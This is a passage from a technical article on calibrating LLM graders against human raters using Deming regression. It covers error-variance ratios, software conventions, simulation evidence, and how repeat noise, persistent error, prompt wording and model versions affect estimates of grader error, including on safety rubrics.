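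The familiar regression lines are special cases. When λ is very large, the human scores have almost no error compared with the model's, and the quadratic reduces to s_hh β = s_hm, the ordinary regression of m on h. When λ is 0, the model's scores have no error, and the slope is s_mm/s_hm, the regression of h on m drawn on the same axes. When λ is 1, the weighted distances become ordinary perpendicular distances, and the fitted line is Adcock's, now called orthogonal regression.

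| Assumed λ | Slope | Intercept | Model score matched to a human 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −1.00 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 | −0.06 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.84 | 5.4 |
| Infinite | 0.53 | 2.07 | 5.3 |

Assuming equal error variances would do little harm here, because the true ratio is close to 1, but the ratio depends on the units. If the grader scored from 0 to 100 while people still scored from 0 to 10, the grader's error variance would be 100 times as large and the correct λ would be 80. Leaving λ at 1 would then give a slope equivalent to 1.29 on the old scale, almost the same as assuming the grader makes no errors. Critics in the 1930s and 1940s rejected orthogonal regression because of this dependence on units. Gillard replies that the line stays the same as long as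 λ changes with the units.

Another popular choice, the reduced major axis, sets λ to the ratio of the observed variances, s_mm/s_hh. The slope is then the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.83 in the example. Educational testers get the same line when they align two scales by matching means and standard deviations. It is correct only if the true λ equals β², so that both sets of scores have the same reliability. It also ignores the strength of the relationship. A grader that assigned scores at random, with the same variance of 4.16, would still get a slope of 0.83 or −0.83, depending on the sign of the sample covariance.

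Orthogonal regression can also fail when the grader's scores are unrelated to the true scores. Fontanari and Santos show that its line then runs parallel to the axis whose scores vary more. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the two sets of scores are related before fitting any of these lines.

Laboratories often use Passing–Bablok regression because outliers barely affect it. It calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes a shifted median. This does not remove the need to know the error ratio, although MedCalc's *Deming Regression*, a guide to a statistics program, describes the method as making no assumption about it. No method can separate the three explanations in the first table. If the scores are normal, the original 1983 version gives a slope of (s_mm + s_hm)/(s_hh + s_hm) in large samples, which is correct only when λ equals β. In the worked example λ happens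 to equal β, but if the model's error variance were 3.2 instead of 1.6, the method would return a slope of 0.97.

### Software conventions

Papers and programs differ in which error they put on top of the ratio. Fontanari and Santos, and also Gillard, divide the vertical-axis error variance by the horizontal one, which gives λ as defined here when human scores are on the horizontal axis. MedCalc does the reverse, as do two other commercial programs, according to NCSS's *Deming Regression* and Analyse-it's *Deming regression*. R Documentation's *Calculate Unweighted Deming Regression and Estimate Standard Errors* defines the ratio in the R package mcr as the error of the reference method over the error of the test method, so it is also the inverse of λ if people are the reference.

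An evaluator who puts human scores on the horizontal axis and enters 0.8 into one of these programs, instead of the correct 1.25, gets a slope of 0.71. The mistake distorts the slope more as the two error variances become more unequal. It has no effect when the ratio is 1, so a test run with the default setting won't reveal it.

Some sources use standard deviations instead of variances. In the textbook chapter, Kummell's ratio is the horizontal standard deviation divided by the vertical one, or 1.12 in the example. The R package deming, documented in *Total Least Squares* (Therneau, 2018), also takes a pattern of standard deviations. The simplest way to check which error a program puts in the numerator is to enter a very large ratio and see which ordinary regression it returns. If it returns the regression of m on h, the model's error is in the numerator.

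### How much a wrong ratio matters

In 1998, the clinical chemist Kristian Linnet used simulations to study the effects of a laboratory specifying the wrong ratio. Analyse-it cites this work in its advice on the common default of 1. The default can be acceptable when the range of the measurements is large compared with their errors. When the range is small, the slope is biased and its standard error is too small, which makes hypothesis tests and confidence intervals misleading.

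The worked example shows why the range of true scores matters. In the table below, the grader and raters stay the same, but the range of true scores changes.

| Variance of true scores | Slope if λ = 0.25 | Slope if λ = 0.8 (correct) | Slope if λ = 1 | Slope if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

When the true scores vary widely, human errors are small compared with the distances between responses, and so are the model's. Both ordinary regressions then lie close to the structural line, and λ has little room to move the slope between them. Near the correct value, raising λ by a small amount d changes the slope by about

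−d × βσ_h² / [σ_T²(β² + λ)]

so the damage is proportional to the ratio of human error variance to true-score variance.

An evaluator can use this by including many very mild and very severe responses in the calibration set. This helps only if the relationship stays linear out to the ends of the scale. To avoid regression to the mean, the evaluator should choose those responses by something other than their scores, such as the type of request.

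When no outside evidence about λ exists, an evaluator can at least report the slope for several values. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* did this with ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, because each method had measured each person only once and no method could serve as the standard. It presented the results as a sensitivity analysis, not as evidence for any one line. In the worked example, the same five ratios give slopes from 0.59 to 1.07, so the evaluator could not say whether the grader compresses the scale.

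### What simulation studies have found

Simulations can test a method because the researcher chooses the true line and can check how closely the method recovers it. Cornbleet and Gochman (1979), in *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis*, compared Deming's method with Mandel's and Bartlett's and found Deming's the most useful. Bartlett's method resembles Wald's but uses the top and bottom thirds of the data. Their rule is that ordinary regression gives a significantly wrong slope when the standard deviation of the error in a single horizontal-axis measurement exceeds 0.2 times the standard deviation of all the horizontal-axis measurements.

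At that threshold, the reliability is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the slope is only 4% too shallow. Human ratings are usually much noisier. In the worked example, the ratio of standard deviations is √(2/6) = 0.58. Scores from the trained essay raters in Sunkavalli's study had correlations between 0.62 and 0.77, which implies a ratio of about 0.5 to 0.6 if both raters were equally noisy and their errors were independent.

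Not everyone agrees that laboratories need a special method. *Regression methods in the comparison of accuracy*, a 1982 simulation study, concluded that even simple regression estimates biases accurately when analysts take basic precautions. Therneau uses data on ferritin, a blood protein, to reject a similar argument. Each time the laboratory changed its reagent, it calibrated the new batch against the old one, so small errors in the slope multiplied over seven changes. The slopes multiply to 0.79 with Deming regression and 0.87 with least squares. Evaluators would face the same compounding if they calibrated each new version of a grader against the previous one.

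Fontanari and Santos tested which method works best when λ is unknown. They compared ordinary regression, orthogonal regression and the reduced major axis, using true slopes of 0.7 and 1.5 and samples of 25, 50 and 100. Each error variance ranged from 0.05 to 3 times the variance of the true values, giving 3,600 combinations. They simulated at least 10,000 data sets for each combination and scored the methods by mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation.

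Orthogonal regression almost never performed best with 25 observations, and with 100 it did so only in a narrow range of conditions where the two error variances were similar. Ordinary regression performed best when the slope and sample were small and the vertical errors were large. The reduced major axis performed best across a wide range of conditions where both measurements were noisy. Fontanari and Santos don't recommend any of the three for finding the true slope, since each makes an assumption about λ that can't be verified from the data. They did not include Deming regression with the correct ratio in the comparison.

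The large-sample formulas show when a wrong correction is worse than none. In the worked example, orthogonal regression gets closer to the true slope than ordinary regression unless the model's error variance exceeds 3.85, almost twice the human error variance. Above that, it overestimates the slope by more than ordinary regression underestimates it. An evaluator who suspects that the grader is much noisier than the human raters should therefore not assume that the default ratio of 1 improves on ordinary regression.

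With the correct ratio, Deming regression is worthwhile even with a small calibration set. If the example's scores are normally distributed and the evaluator has 40 responses, the Deming slope would typically differ from the true slope by about 0.15. The ordinary slope would differ by about 0.29, mostly because it is biased.

*Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison* (Hawkins and Kraker, 2025) gives a more reassuring example, comparing two vitamin D tests whose error-variance ratio was between 12 and 31 according to earlier studies of each test. Its method gave a slope of 1.105 using the earlier estimates, 1.096 with a rough guess of 25, and 1.086 with the default of 1. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of about 25 hardly changed the slope. But the two tests correlated at 0.95, so the two ordinary regression slopes would differ by only about 10%. At the worked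 example's correlation of 0.64, they differ by a factor of 2.4, so a wrong ratio can change an evaluator's slope much more.

### Errors that vary along the scale

So far, σ_h² and σ_m² have been the same for every response. Laboratory instruments rarely behave like this, because their errors tend to grow with the concentration. Hawkins and Kraker describe each instrument by a precision profile, a formula for its error variance at each true value. A common one is

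error variance = σ² + (κT)²

where σ is the error's standard deviation near zero and κ (kappa) is roughly the percentage error at high values. Weighted Deming regression divides each squared distance by the error variance at that point on the scale, so precise measurements have more influence on the line.

The errors of LLM graders and human raters may not grow in proportion to the score. On a scale from 0 to 10, there is little room to disagree about a flat refusal, and errors may be largest for borderline responses in the middle. A laboratory program that assumes proportional error would give the mildest responses the most weight and the most severe ones the least, and that low weight on severe responses could be wrong.

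When error variance differs between responses, the unweighted line still has the correct slope in a large sample if λ is the ratio of the average error variances. This is because the errors affect the observed variances only through those averages. The averages depend on the mixture of responses, however, so a ratio estimated on borderline responses may be wrong for a set that consists mostly of obvious cases.

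Weighting can change the fitted line considerably in small samples. Therneau fits 30 pairs of arsenate measurements from river water, ranging from 0 to about 19 micrograms per litre. The weighted Deming slope is 1.03, the unweighted Deming slope is 1.14, and ordinary regression gives 1.09. Therneau calls the differences important. But the weighted slope has a standard error of 0.17, so we can't tell from these data which line is closest to the truth.

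Many programs use a weighted method that Linnet published in 1990 for errors proportional to the measurement. Hawkins and Kraker found that this method works well only when the two instruments give nearly the same readings. It weights both distances by the average of the two estimated values for each sample, which makes sense only if both instruments use the same scale. Hawkins and Kraker simulated 10,000 sets of 120 pairs with an intercept of 2 and a slope of 1.5. Linnet's method typically missed the slope by 0.24, compared with 0.09 for a method that weighted each instrument separately. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, both missed by about 0.05. Linnet's method is a poor default for calibrating graders, because evaluators calibrate them for the very reason that their scales may differ from the human one.

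Hawkins and Kraker also use a check that needs the two error variances themselves, not just their ratio. If both variances are correct, the vertical distances from the line should have a variance of σ_m² + β²σ_h². In their vitamin D data, the distances had a standard deviation 2.5 times as large as the earlier precision studies predicted. They consider this kind of discrepancy common, because a precision study often misses sources of variation that affect real samples.

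An evaluator can do the same. Suppose, in the worked example, that the evaluator estimates the human error variance correctly but captures only 0.4 of the model's 1.6. The ratio would be 0.2 and the fitted slope 1.11. The distances from that line would have a variance of 4.4, compared with the 2.8 expected from the evaluator's error variances. The evaluator could tell from the mismatch that some error is missing, but not which rater it belongs to.

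### Confidence intervals

The formula for the slope gives no margin of error, and most programs calculate one with the jackknife. StatsDirect's *Method Comparison Regression* describes the procedure:

1. Fit the line to all n responses.
2. Leave out one response, refit the line, and repeat until each response has been left out once.
3. For each response, calculate a pseudo-value: n times the full slope minus (n − 1) times the slope without that response.
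4. Divide the standard deviation of the pseudo-values by √n to get the standard error.
5. Form the interval using the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

The bootstrap draws n responses at random from the calibration set, allowing repeats, and refits the line. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. If the responses come in groups, such as several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator should leave out or draw whole groups, depending on the method, because answers to the same prompt may have similar errors.

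In simulations, Manuilova found that both kinds of interval gave reasonable results even when the data considerably violated the model's assumptions. But estimates from averaged repeat measurements were biased when the new instrument had a matrix effect, meaning that other substances in a sample distorted its reading. A grader's persistent error on a particular response is similar to a matrix effect.

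Evaluators often test whether the grader differs from people by checking whether the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Pioda (2021), in *New ideas for method comparison*, warns that testing these separately raises the overall chance of a false alarm. The two estimates are also closely linked, since every fitted line passes through the means and a slope that is too steep brings an intercept that is too low. Pioda examines a joint test that uses an ellipse of plausible slope and intercept pairs.

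If the evaluator fixes λ in advance, none of these intervals includes uncertainty about it. In the worked example, with 200 normally distributed responses and λ = 0.8, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.67 to 0.93. A hundred times as many responses would make that interval ten times narrower, but if λ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4, the slope could still be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.07. An evaluator who has estimated λ from repeated ratings can include the uncertainty by re-estimating λ in every bootstrap draw.

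### Which errors real graders make

In each of these simulations, the researchers chose the error variances and usually drew the errors independently. The results show how a method performs under those conditions, but not whether an LLM grader and its human raters meet them. For example, a simulation with λ = 1 is no evidence that graders and people are equally noisy. Only real ratings can provide that evidence, and even a good fit to a straight line does not determine the ratio, as the three rows of the first table show.

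Limited evidence suggests that the error-variance ratio λ may differ between rubric items. In Asjad's comparison of an LLM grader with one volunteer, both scored the same 20 pairs of programs, but their rank correlation was 0.91 for the usefulness of a program's comments and only 0.37 for the clarity of its structure. The grader, the volunteer or both must have been less reliable on structure, or the two must have understood the item differently. Each possibility implies a different λ, so a ratio estimated for one rubric item should not be applied to another without new evidence.

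## What grading the same response repeatedly reveals about the model's error

An evaluator can start estimating the variance ratio λ by having the LLM grader score the same responses more than once. Repeats are cheap, and if each request starts a new conversation, the earlier score isn't in the grader's context. A response's true score stays the same between gradings, so any change in its model score is error. But repeats measure only this repeat noise and miss persistent error, which several studies suggest is the larger part of the model's error.

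### Estimating repeat noise

Suppose the grader scores each of n responses k times. Write m_ij for the jth score of response i, and m̄_i for the average of that response's k scores. The estimate of the repeat variance is

repeat variance = Σ_i Σ_j (m_ij − m̄_i)² / [n(k − 1)]

With two gradings per response, the repeat variance simplifies to Σd²/(2n), where d is the difference between a response's two scores and n is the number of responses. We divide by 2 because each difference contains the noise of two gradings. If four responses score 6 and 7, 3 and 3, 8 and 6, and 5 and 5, the differences are 1, 0, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 5, so the repeat variance is 5/8, or about 0.63.

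In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded each of 435 exams four times on a 40-point scale. The differences between pairs of runs averaged almost zero and had a standard deviation of 1.14. The repeat variance is therefore 1.14²/2 = 0.65, and a single grading has a typical random error of 0.8 points.

If the noise is normal and equally large for every response, grading n responses k times each estimates the noise variance with a relative standard error of √(2/[n(k − 1)]), which is 10% for 200 responses graded twice. But some responses are much noisier than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The model gave the same verdict every time on 8 tasks, and departed from its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time on another 8.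 Because the noise varies this much, it is safer to grade many responses twice than to grade a few responses many times.

Papers often report the average of the per-response standard deviations instead of the average of the variances. Squaring the average standard deviation underestimates the repeat variance when the standard deviations differ. If half the responses have a standard deviation of 0 and half have 1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, but the repeat variance is 0.5.

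### Why repeats give the wrong ratio

The grader's error on response i at grading j has two parts:

u_ij = p_i + r_ij

Here p is the persistent error, with variance σ_p², and r is the repeat noise, with variance σ_r². Subtracting one grading from another cancels p, so the estimator recovers only σ_r². The covariance between two gradings of the same response is β²σ_T² + σ_p², which mixes true differences between responses with persistent error, so repeats alone can't distinguish a harmful response from one that the grader always overrates.

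*RAR^2* (2026), which uses repeated verdicts to choose rubrics for training, similarly separates stable differences from noise within each response. The stable part describes the verdicts the grader tends to give, including any mistakes it tends to make.

In the worked example, suppose 0.4 of the model's error variance of 1.6 is repeat noise and 1.2 is persistent error. An evaluator who relies on repeats would estimate the error variance as only 0.4. As the previous section showed, this makes λ 0.2 instead of 0.8 and the Deming slope 1.11 instead of 0.80, even if the human error variance is correct. The evaluator would conclude that the grader stretches the scale by 11%, when it actually compresses it by 20%. The model score matched to a human 6 would be 6.4 instead of 5.8. The evaluator would see no sign of the mistake in the repeats, because two gradings of the same responses would correlate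 at 3.76/4.16 = 0.90, even though the grader's reliability as a measure of T is only 0.62.

Averaging several gradings doesn't solve the problem. The average of k gradings has an error variance of 1.2 + 0.4/k, which never falls below 1.2 however many gradings are averaged, while the evaluator's estimate of it, 0.4/k, shrinks towards zero.

| Model score used | Error variance according to repeats | Actual error variance | Slope using repeats | Slope using correct λ |
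|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Average of 5 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Average of 10 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Grader with no repeat noise | 0 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Averaging repeated grades slightly improves the scores but makes the fitted line slightly worse. In the last row, the grader is deterministic, so it appears to have no error, and Deming regression attributes all the scatter to the human raters.

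Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, mentions a 20-response pilot in which two rounds of grading produced identical scores. The repeat variance was zero, but that doesn't show that the scores were right. In Zhu's main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists with known correct verdicts. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing items and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Errors this concentrated look persistent, but each answer was graded only once, so the study can't confirm that they are.

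Repeat variance can also differ greatly between graders. *GREP* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated rooms, reported a median standard deviation between repeats of 2.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.1 points for Claude Fable 5 on the same scenes. An evaluator who estimated error variance from repeats alone would give Claude Fable 5 a λ about 800 times smaller. The two graders also differed in their absolute scores, so Claude Fable 5's consistency is no evidence that its scores were closer to the truth.

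### How much scores change between repeats

Researchers often summarise repeated scores by the intraclass correlation, the share of their variance that comes from stable differences between responses. Yagubyan also had two OpenAI models score two answers to each of the 29 tasks on a 1-to-10 scale, with 50 gradings per answer. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both graders, the variance among repeated scores of the same answer was 0.36, about 45% of the total.

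Those correlations are low partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If the same repeat variance applied to responses whose stable scores had a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation would be 0.92. Deming regression needs the repeat variance itself, which depends less on the choice of responses.

Other studies have found a similarly wide range. In GREP, with five gradings of each of 12 scenes, repeat noise made up 8% of the variance in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, it made up between 5.5% and 37.5%, depending on the metric and the agent.

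Much of this noise comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) graded 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores matched the intended level of sycophancy about equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88.

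Sunkavalli found much the same in essay grading. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the grader, but changed no grader's average severity by more than 9 points out of 1000. An evaluator can therefore change the λ estimated from repeats by changing the temperature, with little effect on how strict the grader is.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores, however:

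- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) regraded 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0. The average standard deviation was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between 0.13% and 10% of verdicts varied at temperature 0, depending on the grader.
- Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, saw GPT-4o mini's scores vary even with a fixed random seed as well.

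Yagubyan suggests that small rounding differences and the way providers batch requests cause the remaining variation. To know the repeat noise at temperature 0, an evaluator still has to measure it.

### Repeated grading on safety rubrics

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one grader judged saved responses as safe or unsafe five times each, and 98.67% of the responses received the same verdict every time. The paper notes that this measures the grader's repeatability, not the safety of the models. When new responses were generated from the same models, one model's rate of unsafe responses went from 3 percentage points above the baseline to 5.5 points below it.

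To estimate the error-variance ratio λ, the grader must score the same saved response each time. If the chatbot writes a new response for each repeat, the true score may change too, and the variation in scores no longer measures the grader's error alone. In EVA-Bench, differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance on model-graded metrics, more than the grader's randomness did.

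The stability of a benchmark's average score also reveals little about σ_r², because errors on individual responses cancel in the average. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical responses for safety awareness three times and found very small standard deviations for most models. But in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the grader for a general chatbot benchmark, an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point yet changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts.

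*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested how many reruns a safety score needs when no correct labels are available. For safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it. These results are useful for deciding how many runs to average, but the ten-run average includes those nine runs and any persistent error, so a badly biased grader could pass the same test.

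Some safety graders have very little repeat noise, but their σ_m² may still be large because it also includes persistent error, which none of these repeat experiments can estimate.

### How much error returns at every grading

Measuring persistent error requires something to compare the grader with. Sunkavalli's comparison was among the graders themselves. All 12 scored each of the 977 Portuguese essays three times, which made it possible to split the variance of the scores as follows:

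| Source of variation | Variance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | Stable differences between essays on the same topic |
| Topic | 836 | Differences between essay topics |
| Grader | 4,048 | Differences in average severity |
| Grader by topic | 245 | Severity that depends on the topic |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | A grader's stable disagreements about particular essays |
| Replication | 1,877 | Repeat noise |

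An evaluator with only one of these graders would typically find a variance of about 1,877 across repeated grades of the same essay. Comparing that grader with the others reveals a further variance of 3,471 from stable disagreements about particular essays. Repeated grading captures only 35% of the sum of the two.

These figures are a rough guide to the missing error. When an evaluator calibrates a single grader, the 4,048 for severity does not belong in σ_m², because α absorbs it. Some of the 3,471 may arise because graders compress the scale by different amounts, which β would absorb. However, an error that all 12 graders make on the same essay is counted in the essay component, as if it were a real difference in quality.

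Repeated grading made the scores stable but not accurate. Nine of the twelve graders met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency (a coefficient of 0.80) with one grading, and the other three needed two. Even with repeats, the best grader's typical error against human scores was at least as large as the typical gap between two trained raters on three of the four English essay sets.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez compared model judgments with human labels. They collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item at temperature 0.7, under three prompt conditions. One condition left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself.

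Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation between repeated judgments separately for correct and incorrect answers, so real differences between the two groups couldn't raise it. The correlation (ρ) therefore mostly reflects the tendency to make the same mistake on the same item. On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half the answers were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93.

They convert it into an effective number of independent ratings:

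effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the least correlated errors under the standard prompt, doubling the repeats from 10 to 20 would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, however many repeats the evaluator collects. (Zhang and Martinez go on to fit a latent-class model, which estimates error rates without knowing the correct labels.)

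In the worked example, the persistent share of the error is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so by the same formula ten repeats are equivalent to 10/7.75 = 1.29 independent ratings. Dividing 1.6 by 1.29 gives the 1.24 in the table above. If graders' scores behaved like these verdicts, the full error variance would be 1/(1 − ρ) times the repeat variance, a factor of 2 to 14.

That range is too wide to use as a correction factor, and it may not apply to harm ratings on a ten-point scale. The models are small by current standards, and their task had definite answers. Mistakes in the human labels would also look like persistent errors by the models. Still, every model in the study, including the largest, repeated its mistakes.

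Zhang and Martinez also asked the models to rate each item's difficulty, to see whether these ratings explained why some items had repeated errors. The ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable ratings. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a grader's difficulty ratings to identify which of its scores contain persistent error.

### What changing the prompt or the model adds

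Even without known answers, an evaluator can expose some persistent error by rewording the grading prompt. Error that depends on the exact wording stays the same across repeats of one prompt but changes when the wording changes.

To measure the effect of wording, the evaluator grades each response once with each of two wordings and takes the differences. Half the variance of those differences estimates the repeat noise plus the error specific to a wording. A change in overall severity doesn't affect this estimate, because the variance ignores the average difference. Subtracting the repeat variance leaves the variance due to wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends comparing against an unchanged rerun, since otherwise an evaluator would attribute ordinary noise to the wording.

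The wording of a grading prompt can greatly affect grades on safety rubrics. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each one at temperature 0 to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, rewording moved the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

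Most of the effect of wording looks like a change in strictness. In all four groups of prompts, the third wording tended to produce the most verdicts of "harmful". The effect also varied by type of request, from 39.6 points for copyright to none for harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording's verdicts are correct.

Changing the grader model can expose errors that persist after rewording. Dalerci and colleagues compared three models from different companies on 200 items per metric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 between graders, versus 0.043 to 0.054 between repeats of one grader. Differences in average strictness explain part of this gap, but the graders also ranked the items differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68.

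*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in verdicts on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether responses cross safety lines in 12 hazard categories. Disagreements between graders about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The second figure is more relevant to σ_m² because σ_m² excludes a grader's overall strictness.

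Suppose the 1.2 of persistent error in the worked example consists of 0.3 that depends on the wording, 0.5 that depends on the model, and 0.4 that is common to all available graders.

| What the evaluator measures | Model error variance | λ | Deming slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats only | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Repeats and wordings | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Repeats, wordings and models | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
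| All the error | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each addition brings the slope closer to the correct value, but none can account for the last 0.4. An evaluator who used only repeats and wordings would conclude that the grader doesn't compress the scale at all.

An incomplete estimate of the model's error variance can still be useful as a minimum. If the human and model errors are independent, the slope can't exceed (s_mm − minimum σ_m²)/s_hm. The repeat variance of 0.4 lowers this upper limit from 1.30 to 1.18, without any information about the human raters. A minimum of 1.2 would lower it to 0.93, enough to show that the grader compresses the scale. However, the error variance from a panel of models is an average across the panel, so it's a minimum for the evaluator's grader only if that grader is at least as error-prone as the average.

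### Which variations count as error

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to divide the variance among these sources using generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. If an evaluator averages scores over a number of wordings (n_w), models (n_g) and runs of each combination (n_r), the error variance that affects comparisons between responses is

σ²_wording/n_w + σ²_model/n_g + σ²_both/(n_w n_g) + σ_r²/(n_w n_g n_r)

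The first two terms cover disagreements about particular responses that depend on the wording or the model. The third covers disagreements specific to one combination of wording and model. Running each combination again reduces only the last term.

Kishore illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 emails by English learners. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed at 0.93. The reliability of one score fell to 0.74 when errors due to the prompt's wording and the choice of model were also counted. Grading five times with the same setup raised it only to 0.78, while four gradings split between two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures don't describe real graders.

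The right error variance depends on how the evaluator will use the scores:

- **One grader with one prompt:** σ_m² includes all of that setup's persistent error, including errors due to its particular wording and model. α and β absorb its overall severity and compression.
- **An average over several wordings or models:** the errors specific to each wording or model shrink as the formula shows.
- **Scores from different prompts or models, without separate calibration:** differences in severity count as error as well.

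Generalizability theory is easy to misapply to the first case. Kishore explains that if a study uses a fixed panel of models and makes no claim about others, the models' particular disagreements stop counting as error. In the simulation, this raises the reliability of a panel of three models and four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98. This approach is correct for describing how those models rate a response. But Deming regression compares the grader with T, which human ratings define, so if the grader always overrates polite responses, that is still an error even if the evaluator will use no other grader.

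Researchers also disagree about which prompts are similar enough to compare. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a prompt with reordered rubric items or a different framing as a new measuring instrument. Kishore allows changes to the order of the score descriptions and to the grader's assigned role, as long as the rubric keeps the same meaning. The wider definition will usually produce a larger error variance. Under either definition, a prompt that adds a new criterion measures a different quality, so differences between its scores and the original prompt's don't belong in σ_m².

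Zhu warns that three prompt wordings are too few to estimate the wording component precisely, and Kishore recommends six to ten. In Kishore's simulation, the LLM graders favoured longer emails but the human raters did not. Neither repeated grading nor changing the wording and model detected this preference, because every grader shared it.

### Why the estimate applies to only one version

A repeat variance describes one model version with one prompt at one temperature. In Sunkavalli's study, it differed between graders by a factor of about six. Sunkavalli also compared the average severity of five older models with that of their successors:

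| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. Sunkavalli used models hosted on a commercial platform, so changes to the platform's software may have contributed. Repeated grading with a single version would not reveal these changes, because each version could give a response the same grade every time.

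Recalibration can correct a change in average score, but agreement with the human scores also changed clearly in four of the five comparisons. The change in severity could explain some of this, because it affects the agreement statistic that Sunkavalli used. But β or σ_m² could also have changed, so an evaluator shouldn't correct only α and keep the old λ.

An evaluator can detect a change in severity with little effort by regrading a fixed set of responses with both versions of the grader. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100. The evaluator needs to save the responses and their old scores in advance, because the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study.

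## Measuring human error and putting the ratio together

The denominator of λ is the human error variance, σ_h². An evaluator can estimate it by having one person rate the same responses twice, or by having different people rate them. The two designs measure different errors, and the Deming slope depends on which one the evaluator uses.

### What each design measures

A person's score for a response has four parts:

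h_ij = T_i + c_j + q_ij + r_ij

- **T_i** is the true score of response i, here the average rating that a specified population would give it.
- **c_j** is person j's strictness: how far that person scores above or below the population on average.
- **q_ij** is person j's settled disagreement about response i. Someone who thinks that dangerous information is harmless if it is easy to find will rate certain responses low every time.
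- **r_ij** is a slip, such as a misread sentence, which changes if the person rates the response again.

If the same person rates a response twice, subtracting one score from the other cancels both c and q, so half the variance of the differences is the variance of the slips alone. If two different people rate it, the difference includes both their settled disagreements and their slips.

Suppose the human error variance of 2 in the worked example consists of 0.5 from slips and 1.5 from settled disagreement. The model's error variance is still 1.6, of which 0.4 is repeat noise.
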